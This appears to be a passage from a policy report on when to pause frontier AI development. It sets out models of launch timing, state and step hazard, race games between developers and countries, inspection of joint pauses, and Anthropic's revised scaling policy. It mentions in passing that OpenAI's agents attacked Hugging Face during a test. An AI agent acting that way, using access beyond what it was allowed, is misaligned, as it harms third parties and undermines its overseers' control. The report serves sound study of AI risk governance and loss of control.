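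An extension of the model that appeared online in November 2024 adds a pause. In this version, AI brings 30 percent growth at a yearly risk of 1 percent, the economy grows by 2 percent without AI, and a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the planner cares a lot about the distant future or the pause cuts the risk by a tenth. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, and in some cases it lowers it by around 0.4 percent.

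The same extension searched for the best length of pause. In August 2025 its author reported that an error had made the code settle on local rather than global optima, and that the corrected code found worthwhile pauses for some settings. The post still shows the table of pause lengths from the faulty code, so the table is poor evidence against pausing.

### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

Jones makes an exception to his caution for an AI that greatly reduced mortality. Such an AI could justify much larger risks, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from gains of this kind and takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

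He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it went well, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching extends lives on average as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The limit on x is 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

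The choice is usually about when to launch, though, and safety research lowers x in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research lowers the launch risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

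(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table applies this to several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

If the starting risk is 50 percent, the wait is longest when safety research lowers the risk at a moderate rate. A reduction of 1 percent a year is too small to justify the deaths during the wait, while research that cuts the risk by 90 percent a year soon removes most of it.

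Progress probably won't be steady, so Bostrom also divides the future into phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that they could deploy. During this phase, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they make moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress is then very rapid for some weeks or months (2a), fast for about a year (2b), roughly the same as in Phase 1 for several years (2c), and very slow after that (2d).

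This pattern favours a short pause at the start of Phase 2. By the formula, if research halves the launch risk every year, developers should wait until the risk falls to 3.4 percent. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, they should wait only until it falls to 19 percent. So when research slows from the first rate to the second, any system with a risk between 3.4 and 19 percent becomes ready to launch. The best pause therefore often ends when the rapid progress does, after months or a few years. In some cases it is even worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the period when research is most productive. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

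When to launch depends heavily on whose interests count. People alive today lose a lot by waiting because they are ageing, but humanity as a whole does not die of old age. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 percent a year, and that a successful launch would remove that danger. If research lowers the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the risk at which to launch falls from 19 percent for people alive today to 0.9 percent for humanity as a whole, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 9.4 years to about 38. Bostrom leaves this impersonal view to future work, though he notes that he argued in 2003 that it can justify very long delays.

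People alive today would also disagree, since the old and the ill lose more by waiting than the young and healthy. Bostrom does not treat his result as an argument for any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, if governments paused too early, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

### State hazard and step hazard

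In Bostrom's model, the danger from AI arises at a single moment, the launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper by the economist Li Gan, instead spreads the danger over the whole increase from one level of capability to a higher one. The catastrophe Gan models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The danger again consists of state hazard, which builds up each month a model is in use, and step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

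Gan combines the two in a formula for λ, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of λ over all months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

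Moving at half speed does not help a developer that learns nothing about safety. It spends twice as long at every level, which doubles the state hazard, and still takes the same steps. In the earlier example, a pause helped without any learning only because growing compute let the developer move through the dangerous levels faster afterwards.

Gan's scenario is the 18-month progression described earlier, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. At full speed, it has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. The developer uses half of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Progress accelerates so sharply that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

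This is an unrefereed working paper, and Gan fitted the scenario to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, not to data. The most important number is the productivity of safety research. In the scenario, a month of it at the usual 5 percent share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. To get this figure, Gan started from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict outside assessment of each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held fixed, and solved for the productivity that would produce the same result. The scenario therefore assumes that an early pause works well, but it can still help compare pauses at different dates.

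### The value of a month

Suppose the developer pauses for a month at some point in the climb. Call the safety knowledge it gains m, the cumulative hazard still ahead A, and the monthly hazard of standing still w. The new knowledge reduces every later hazard by about a share m, which saves m × A. Meanwhile the developer still operates its current model, which adds w. The value of the month is

v = mA − w.

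This v is unrelated to Jones's value of life. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so v is 0.117. A one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. The table shows v through the climb, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Month | Danger removed (mA) | Danger of standing still (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
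| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month's pause falls for two reasons. The developer has already taken some of the steps that new knowledge would have made safer, and the model it keeps running during the pause is more dangerous. From month 15.9 onwards, v is negative, so pausing adds to the danger.

Given these dates, a slow trigger can start the pause too late to help. With the five-month delay from the earlier threshold example, a developer that meant to pause in month 12 would pause in month 17, when pausing does more harm than the research does good. The formula assumes that the developer keeps using the model during the pause; switching it off would lower w.

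A pause is worth more if the developer also moves the compute it used for capability research into safety research. Safety's share of compute rises elevenfold, from 5 to 55 percent. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, Gan assumes that knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast. This faster growth raises m to 0.186 and the value of the first month to 0.255.

A 12-month pause at the start builds up 2.23 units of knowledge, enough to cut all later danger to about 11 percent of its original level. The cumulative hazard ahead falls from 1.386 to 0.149, and the year of waiting adds about 0.011. The total of 0.160 corresponds to a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, down from 75 percent. This result assumes that the developer then follows its original path a year late and gives its spare compute to customers. It could instead go faster, because its compute has grown fourfold during the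 pause.

The 75 percent starting point is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. If the chance at full speed is 5 percent and productivity is the same, mA and w shrink in proportion, so v still turns negative in month 15.9. But the first month of the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.4 percentage points instead of 3. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 0.2 percent of people die of other causes each month, so the first month would be slightly worthwhile even on his person-affecting view.

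### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to slow down a leading developer, which Gan describes as follows:

- The developer stops improving its frontier models for a time and uses all its compute to serve customers.
- It reserves minimum shares of its compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
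- It uses only older models to help with AI research, for example models from nine months earlier.
- It keeps its risk below a ceiling, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Gan adds a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, and adjusts each rule so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule when safety research is as productive as in the fitted scenario and when it is a quarter as productive. With no rule, the chance is 75 percent in both cases.

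| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65% | Over 99% |
| Older models for research | 68% | 87% |

The rules that move compute into safety research early do best in both columns. The ceiling does worst when research is weak, even though it is the only rule that limits danger directly. Under this rule, the developer runs at full speed until the danger reaches the ceiling, and by then it has a strong model. It then operates that model for extra months while it slowly learns how to make further progress safe. Even if the danger is lower each month, the total can be higher because the danger lasts for more months.

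A developer could better meet a ceiling by learning before it has to, but whether it can do so in time depends on how much it must learn. A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on monthly danger and a deadline on delay, because too long a delay could let a rival take the lead. In the scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and the deadline is that every level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months late.

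Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The developer needs 4.05 units of knowledge to bring the hazard down to the ceiling. If it puts all its compute into safety research, it gains 0.236 units a month and needs 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as in the fitted scenario, even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too short, so no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

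A developer also has to spend some compute on making progress, so productivity at 0.57 of the fitted value is not quite enough to show that it can succeed. Gan's learn-then-replay policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original path exactly a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, following that path takes one eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest stays in safety research. Nobody knows whether another policy could keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

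At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the early learning rather than the ceiling, because a developer that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed.

Customers get no service for those 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The percentage looks modest only because service becomes much more valuable after the climb. A real company would probably run out of money long before the 30 months ended unless somebody paid it to wait. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the developer would need to learn for only 7.5 months, and customers would lose about 4 percent of the five-year value.

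Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so no regulator can yet honestly promise both how long a delay will last and how much danger will remain afterward. A regulator could instead set how developers use their compute. It would then know the length of the delay but not the remaining danger.

### An early pause or a late one

Gan's basic scenario favours learning first, while Bostrom favours delaying the pause until AGI exists, but their reasoning is similar. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk that a year's research removes is greater than what people lose through a year's delay. Gan makes the same comparison month by month, but counts the danger from the model in use where Bostrom counts deaths from other causes. Both conclude that waiting eventually stops being worthwhile.

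The two models' pause dates are closer than "early" and "late" suggest. Gan's month 0 is when AI fully automates software engineering, so learning first means pausing when AI is already very capable. Neither model supports pausing while AI is still weak.

They differ mainly in what they assume safety researchers can learn from weaker models. In Gan's basic scenario, a month of research is equally productive at every level, and everything researchers learn about one model protects all later ones. Gan then relaxes both assumptions for the 12-month pause in which research compute is moved to safety.

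| Productivity by the end of the climb | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, pausing at once | Chance, pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Either change alone hardly moves the best date, but when both hold, the developer should start the pause in month 9.2. By then research is 22 percent more productive than at the start, and its results have less time to go out of date. Together, these effects mean that a month of research gives any later model 39 percent more protection. The developer gives up little by waiting, since only about 6 percent of the danger falls in the first nine months.

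But a developer that pauses at once in this last case still gets most of the benefit, ending at 30 percent instead of 27. A developer unsure which case it is in therefore risks little by starting the pause early and more by starting it late, because the danger of standing still rises steeply in the final months.

This may understate the case for Bostrom's later pause, which depends on a sudden jump in productivity when researchers get the real system. If research went from removing 10 percent of the risk a year to removing 90 percent, r would rise 22-fold, far more than the threefold rise that Gan tests. Bostrom infers such a jump from the advantages of studying the real system and having its help, but he has no measurement of it either.

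His argument also depends on developers being able to build and study AGI without causing the catastrophe. He places the danger at launch, so in his model a developer can have AGI in the laboratory and still decide whether to take the risk. If step hazard is large, the developer has already taken much of the risk by the time Phase 2 begins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so some harm can come before launch. The case for pausing late gets stronger as developers get better at containing their models during research.

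Developers could begin to measure how well safety knowledge carries over by applying the safety methods developed for one model to the next, before improving those methods. Suppose a method that prevented 90 percent of some kind of failure in the old model prevents only 68 percent in the new one. It now reduces failures by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10, which in Gan's units is a loss of half the knowledge. Gan's least favourable case spreads a loss of that size over the entire climb. Developers who found it between one model and the next would have good reason to save more of their pause for later.

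## Waiting when a rival can move first

The models of when to pause left out rivals who react. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a rival only as the 12-month limit on delay. If a rival can take the step while a developer waits, the developer may lose the whole gain without preventing the harm.

### Two developers and one prize

The scaling step from the earlier example gains 10 if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 9 but allows a test that catches 75 percent of dangers. If the chance of danger is 3 percent, a developer with no rivals should wait, because the expected value of waiting is 7.23 and that of scaling at once is 3.70.

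Now suppose two developers, A and B, can take the same step. Whoever takes it first gets the whole gain, and they split it if they move together. If the step is dangerous, both lose 200, whether one or both of them took it. The table shows A's expected payoff, and B's is symmetric.

| | B waits and tests | B scales now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits and tests | 2.87 | −6.00 |
| A scales now | 3.70 | −1.15 |

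A and B each do better by scaling, whatever the other does. Both therefore scale and expect to lose 1.15 each, although each would have gained 2.87 if both had waited.

A large enough lead makes waiting worthwhile. Suppose B will take the step as soon as it can, and the test gives no answer for a year. If A is more than a year ahead, it can finish the test and still go first, so waiting is again worth 7.23. If its lead is shorter, B moves first and A gets −6. A developer that is unsure of its lead should wait only if it is at least 73 percent confident that the lead exceeds a year. If its estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within three months of the true lead, it needs an estimated lead of about 14 months to justify waiting.

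Shorter leads are useful if the test gives results along the way. A test that finds the same share of the remaining dangers each month would catch half the dangers in six months. With a reliable six-month lead, A could test until just before B arrived and then take the step. This plan is worth 6.2 and gets most of the benefit of the full year.

### When both sides share the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a similar race between two countries. Each can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and if it is not, both countries lose D. If all goes well, the follower still gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

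leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both lines contain the ruin term (1 − π)D, because a country that holds back suffers the catastrophe too. When a country compares leading with following, the term cancels. The country prefers to lead once V exceeds the preemption threshold,

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe affects only the survival threshold, above which the leader's own expected payoff is positive:

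(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, each country wants to go first even though the leader expects a loss. The table shows the thresholds when the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1 and the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe.

| Threshold for V | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 1.1 | 1.1 |
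| Survival | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| A planner who counts both countries' losses | 23.3 | 45.6 |

If V is 10 and D is 100, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower expects to lose 10. Each country would rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. A worse catastrophe widens the region where this happens without making either country more cautious.

The race intensifies if each country thinks its own AGI is safer. With D = 100, a country that gives its own AGI a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent gains 9 by going first, even if the AGI is worth nothing to it. Tan would change the payoffs by making whoever deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit money posted in advance, or by sharing the prize. In the example with D = 100, the follower would need 48 percent of the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe.

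Tan presents this as an option model in which V grows at random, but he acknowledges that the result does not depend on the random growth. He derives both thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment and leaves valuing the option to wait to later work. His survival threshold is therefore only a break-even point. A country with no rival would often wait beyond it, as the single developer did in earlier examples, so competition may distort decisions over a wider range than the region he identifies.

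Leaving out the option to wait also makes deterrence look weaker than it may be. Tan has to assume that somebody deploys now to compare leading with following. In the two-developer example, the danger has no effect on A's choice only if B scales. A then gains 4.85 by scaling too, however bad the catastrophe. If B waits, A adds to the danger by scaling, so the size of the loss matters. With a loss of 240 instead of 200, A would do better to wait if B also waited.

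A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, likewise finds that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their game takes place before the race starts, whereas in his the rival is already accelerating. The disagreement is largely about what each rival expects the other to do, and an agreement or a frightening incident could change those expectations. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work despite having close rivals. Those halts were short and partial, so they are weak evidence of how two governments would behave.

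Tan also assumes that researchers always learn more about safety while they wait. The chance of a safe AGI is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 a year, the chance reaches 63 percent after ten years and 90 percent after 23. The ruin term cancels even without this assumption, so the countries would still race if π were fixed. But a pause would then not make deployment safer, and the countries would leave the region only if the AGI became more valuable. If researchers learn mainly by scaling, stopping the race does not by itself make deployment safe.

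### Current estimates of the lead

Most estimates put the US about half a year ahead of China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, estimated the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). These figures may be too low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often keep their strongest models internal for longer before release.

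Benchmark scores suggest a closer race. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench test after a DeepSeek release in September, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. But a gap in scores does not translate directly into a lead in months, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot also claims its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

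The gaps between companies are smaller and less well measured. A Stanford report found in April 2025 that no company had a clear lead, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). In November 2026, Amodei said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests this has not changed much. A company in that position could not finish the year-long test in the example unless its rivals waited too.

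### How long a leader can pause alone

A country can usually pause for longer than its lead, because its rival gradually runs out of things to copy. In the simplest version of Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that has been keeping pace needs

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

times its original lag to catch up with a leader that stops, where u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research. If copying supplies 80 percent of its progress, u is 4 and a six-month lag becomes a 12-month wait. If copying supplies half, the wait is just over eight months.

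Gan's full model also gives the leader 12 months, but this number is an input. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then chose the follower's research speed and rate of copying to match. The rest of the calibration consists of the 18-month climb described earlier and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

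A figure of about a year has some support. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give them a 13-month lead, but Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, or training on the answers of stronger models. The 13-month figure assumes no distillation at all. It doesn't measure how quickly China would catch up with a leader that has stopped, which nobody has observed.

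Even if the leader stays ahead, its pause may not make the world much safer. In Gan's scenario, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, and 29 percent if the leader spends 12 months on safety research first. These figures apply if the first country to finish the climb also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower finishes its climb anyway, the pause reduces the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

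How a leader slows down also matters. A ceiling on monthly risk slows the last part of the rise in capability, which is where the AI Futures Project would most like to slow down because the danger is greatest there. In Gan's scenario, this ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up while both countries have very capable models. Limiting capability research to 5 percent of the leader's compute and reserving 25 percent for safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the chance to 41 percent.

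### Why a joint pause runs out of time

As compute grows during a joint pause, a follower would need less time to catch up in secret, which leaves inspectors less time to detect cheating.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but only 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and the other country resumes work. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

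The countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 percent as the available time shrinks. They leave the agreement when the value of pausing, minus the cost of monitoring, is less than the 1.0 they would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
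| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The value falls to 1.0 at month 18.9. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence about either, so this date only illustrates the mechanism. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement can begin. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's proposal for the US and China to pause together for five years would need better terms than the baseline.

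Similar rivals have more trouble agreeing to a pause. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the two countries could never reach an agreement. Companies a few months apart would have much the same problem policing a secret pact among themselves.

Losing the lead during the pause may not be decisive, though Gan also treats it that way. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, which does nothing until the planned restart after 36 months. The leader still finishes the climb first, in month 39.6. The shrinking response time therefore matters only if a country can use a temporary lead before either side finishes.

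The danger of racing can also undermine the agreement. When Gan uses the scenario's 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume work after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to resume does not deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to become credible, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Contrary to Tan's result, the risk of a shared catastrophe does restrain the leader here, by making it unwilling to enforce the pause.

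### Whether to pause alone

Some people would support pausing alone only with a sufficient lead. Anthropic also wrote this condition into its policy in February 2026. The AI Futures Project suggests that America set its limit on risk at the level it could reach alone while staying ahead of China, then tighten the limit if China regulates too. It argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. ChinaTalk agrees that the US could probably slow down alone and keep its lead. If copying saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold back their models for six months longer, both sides' best models might be delayed by about the same amount.

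This position gives governments a reason to widen the lead before they need it. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead mainly to compute and wants them to keep it. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lets a leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12. With better protection against copying, a US slowdown would also slow China less, but the leader would start further ahead.

Others would pause only if their rivals did too. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Within one country, a law can make companies pause together, and OpenAI argues that democratic processes, rather than any one lab, should decide the pace. An enforced rule would raise each developer's payoff in the two-developer example from −1.15 to 2.87. However, a developer that refuses to pause until everyone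 agrees will keep scaling during the negotiations, which may take years.

A third position is to pause even if a rival may move first, because the first mover gains nothing from a shared catastrophe. The two-developer example, as it stands, does not support this. If B is going to scale anyway, pausing does not reduce the danger, and A gives up its half of the prize.

The answer changes if each developer's step brings its own danger. Suppose each step has a separate 3 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. If B scales, A gets −6 by holding back and −7.1 by scaling as well, so A should hold back. But if B holds back, scaling first is still worth 3.70 to A, so each developer would prefer the other to wait.

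A's restraint may also persuade B to wait. With a shared 3 percent danger, A needs at least a 55 percent chance of persuading B for holding back to be worthwhile. With a 50 percent danger, a 2.5 percent chance is enough, because A gives up little by holding back if it would probably not survive to enjoy the prize. People who expect the next step to be fatal can therefore sensibly favour stopping first even if they doubt that anyone will follow.

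## Whether a pause rule holds when it binds

An agreement to wait helps only if each side expects the other to keep it once waiting requires a sacrifice. A single developer's promise has the same weakness, because the developer gives up almost nothing until a test shows danger, and after that it loses sales, and perhaps its lead over rivals, with every week of waiting. Economists call a rule time-consistent if whoever made it still wants to follow it when its condition is met. The rule in the earlier theorem on speed limits is time-consistent for a regulator that cares about the public's losses. A company that sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and enforces its own halts also has its own interests to consider.

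### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a company promises to drop a scaling step if the chance of danger exceeds 4.3 percent, the threshold found earlier for a step that gains 9 if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous. The company would keep the whole gain but bear only a tenth of the harm. The promise attracts good staff and trusting customers, which are worth 1. The company thinks there is one chance in ten that a later test will put the danger at 10 percent. Otherwise the promise will not stop it from taking the step.

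After such a test result, the step is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.9 to everyone together, but 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1 to the company. When the company makes the promise, it can expect to give up an average of 0.61 by keeping it. That is less than the 1 it gains by making the promise, so a company that intends to keep the promise has good reason to make it. Once the bad result arrives, the company already has its staff and customers, and keeping the promise means giving up 6.1. It will do so only if it would lose more than that from resignations, lost business or fines by breaking the promise.

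Sometimes the company should revise its rule. If better research shows that the test exaggerated the danger, and the true figure is 3 percent, the step is worth 2.73 to everyone together. But the company gains by going ahead whether or not the test exaggerated the danger, so outsiders can't judge the danger from its wish to revise and need direct evidence.

Karnofsky suggested in December 2024 that critics worry less about rigour and more about whether companies revise their commitments often, list the open questions and eventually resolve them. The list of questions is a good test because outsiders can check the answers, but counting revisions is a poor one, since a company could be loosening its rule each time.

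### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic kept to its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, when it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. The policy's higher levels might have forced it to pause for years, and in February 2026 it withdrew its pledge to pause. It had not announced that any model had reached a level whose safeguards it lacked, so it withdrew the pledge before the pledge required a pause.

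Anthropic widened the exceptions to its policy over time. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 revision let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own unless it had a significant lead. That condition may seldom be met because the leading American companies are so closely matched.

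Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors went ahead. The company gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that it could not meet alone. The first reflects what Anthropic learned about its tests, and the other two concern how hard the promise was to keep. None is evidence that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Kaplan's argument is still serious, because in the earlier example of two developers facing the same danger, one that holds back alone prevents nothing. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause that ignored them was always likely to fail.

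Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, objected that other people had relied on the promise. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. Anyone who chose Anthropic for its pause pledge gave up another job for something the company later withdrew. A rival that copied the pledge, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, would have a similar complaint. A company can be justified in changing its rule because of what it has honestly learned, but that does not compensate the people who acted on the old rule.

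Version 3.0 replaces the pledge with regular risk reports, so outsiders can learn more about the danger but have less idea of what Anthropic will do about it. The company has also become more cautious about making promises. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures of November 2026, including the delay to pretraining, as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them without breaking a promise.

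### Evaluators, audits and existing laws

Someone other than the developer could check whether the condition has been met, or decide what happens next. Outside evaluators working inside the company can do the checking. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit them and OpenAI said it would follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that their job is to verify that a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes and finished models. They could notice if a company quietly changed a threshold. By making a broken promise public, they make it more damaging to the company, but they cannot stop a training run.

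Audits of risk reports depend on what the auditor is allowed to demand. thezvi supports them but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He also asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. The companies may help decide, since thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

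California's SB-53 can punish a company for violating its own framework, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about one eighty-thousandth of the $81.3 billion that UA.News reports Anthropic raised when it went public in November. The law also gives every company a reason to promise less, because it punishes broken promises without setting their minimum content. Anthropic prepared a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB-53 separate from its scaling policy, which thezvi takes as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real", though there may be innocent reasons for having two.

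SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Lawfare notes, though startups dispute that this threshold spares them the burden of compliance. The European Union has stronger powers over release. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers concern models on the European market, so they are better suited to reversing a release than to preventing a training run.

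### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law that would let outsiders block a step in AI development. It would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Diario TI reports that regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, modelled on bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

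The speed limit, which Amodei compares to a reactor's control rod, targets recursive self-improvement. He accepts AI as a research aid but opposes letting a model build its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

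Amodei also proposes a principle for the pace of progress more generally. He would have an agency set capability thresholds rather than cap computing power. The agency would block companies from training or deploying models beyond those thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He gives no figures for the thresholds.

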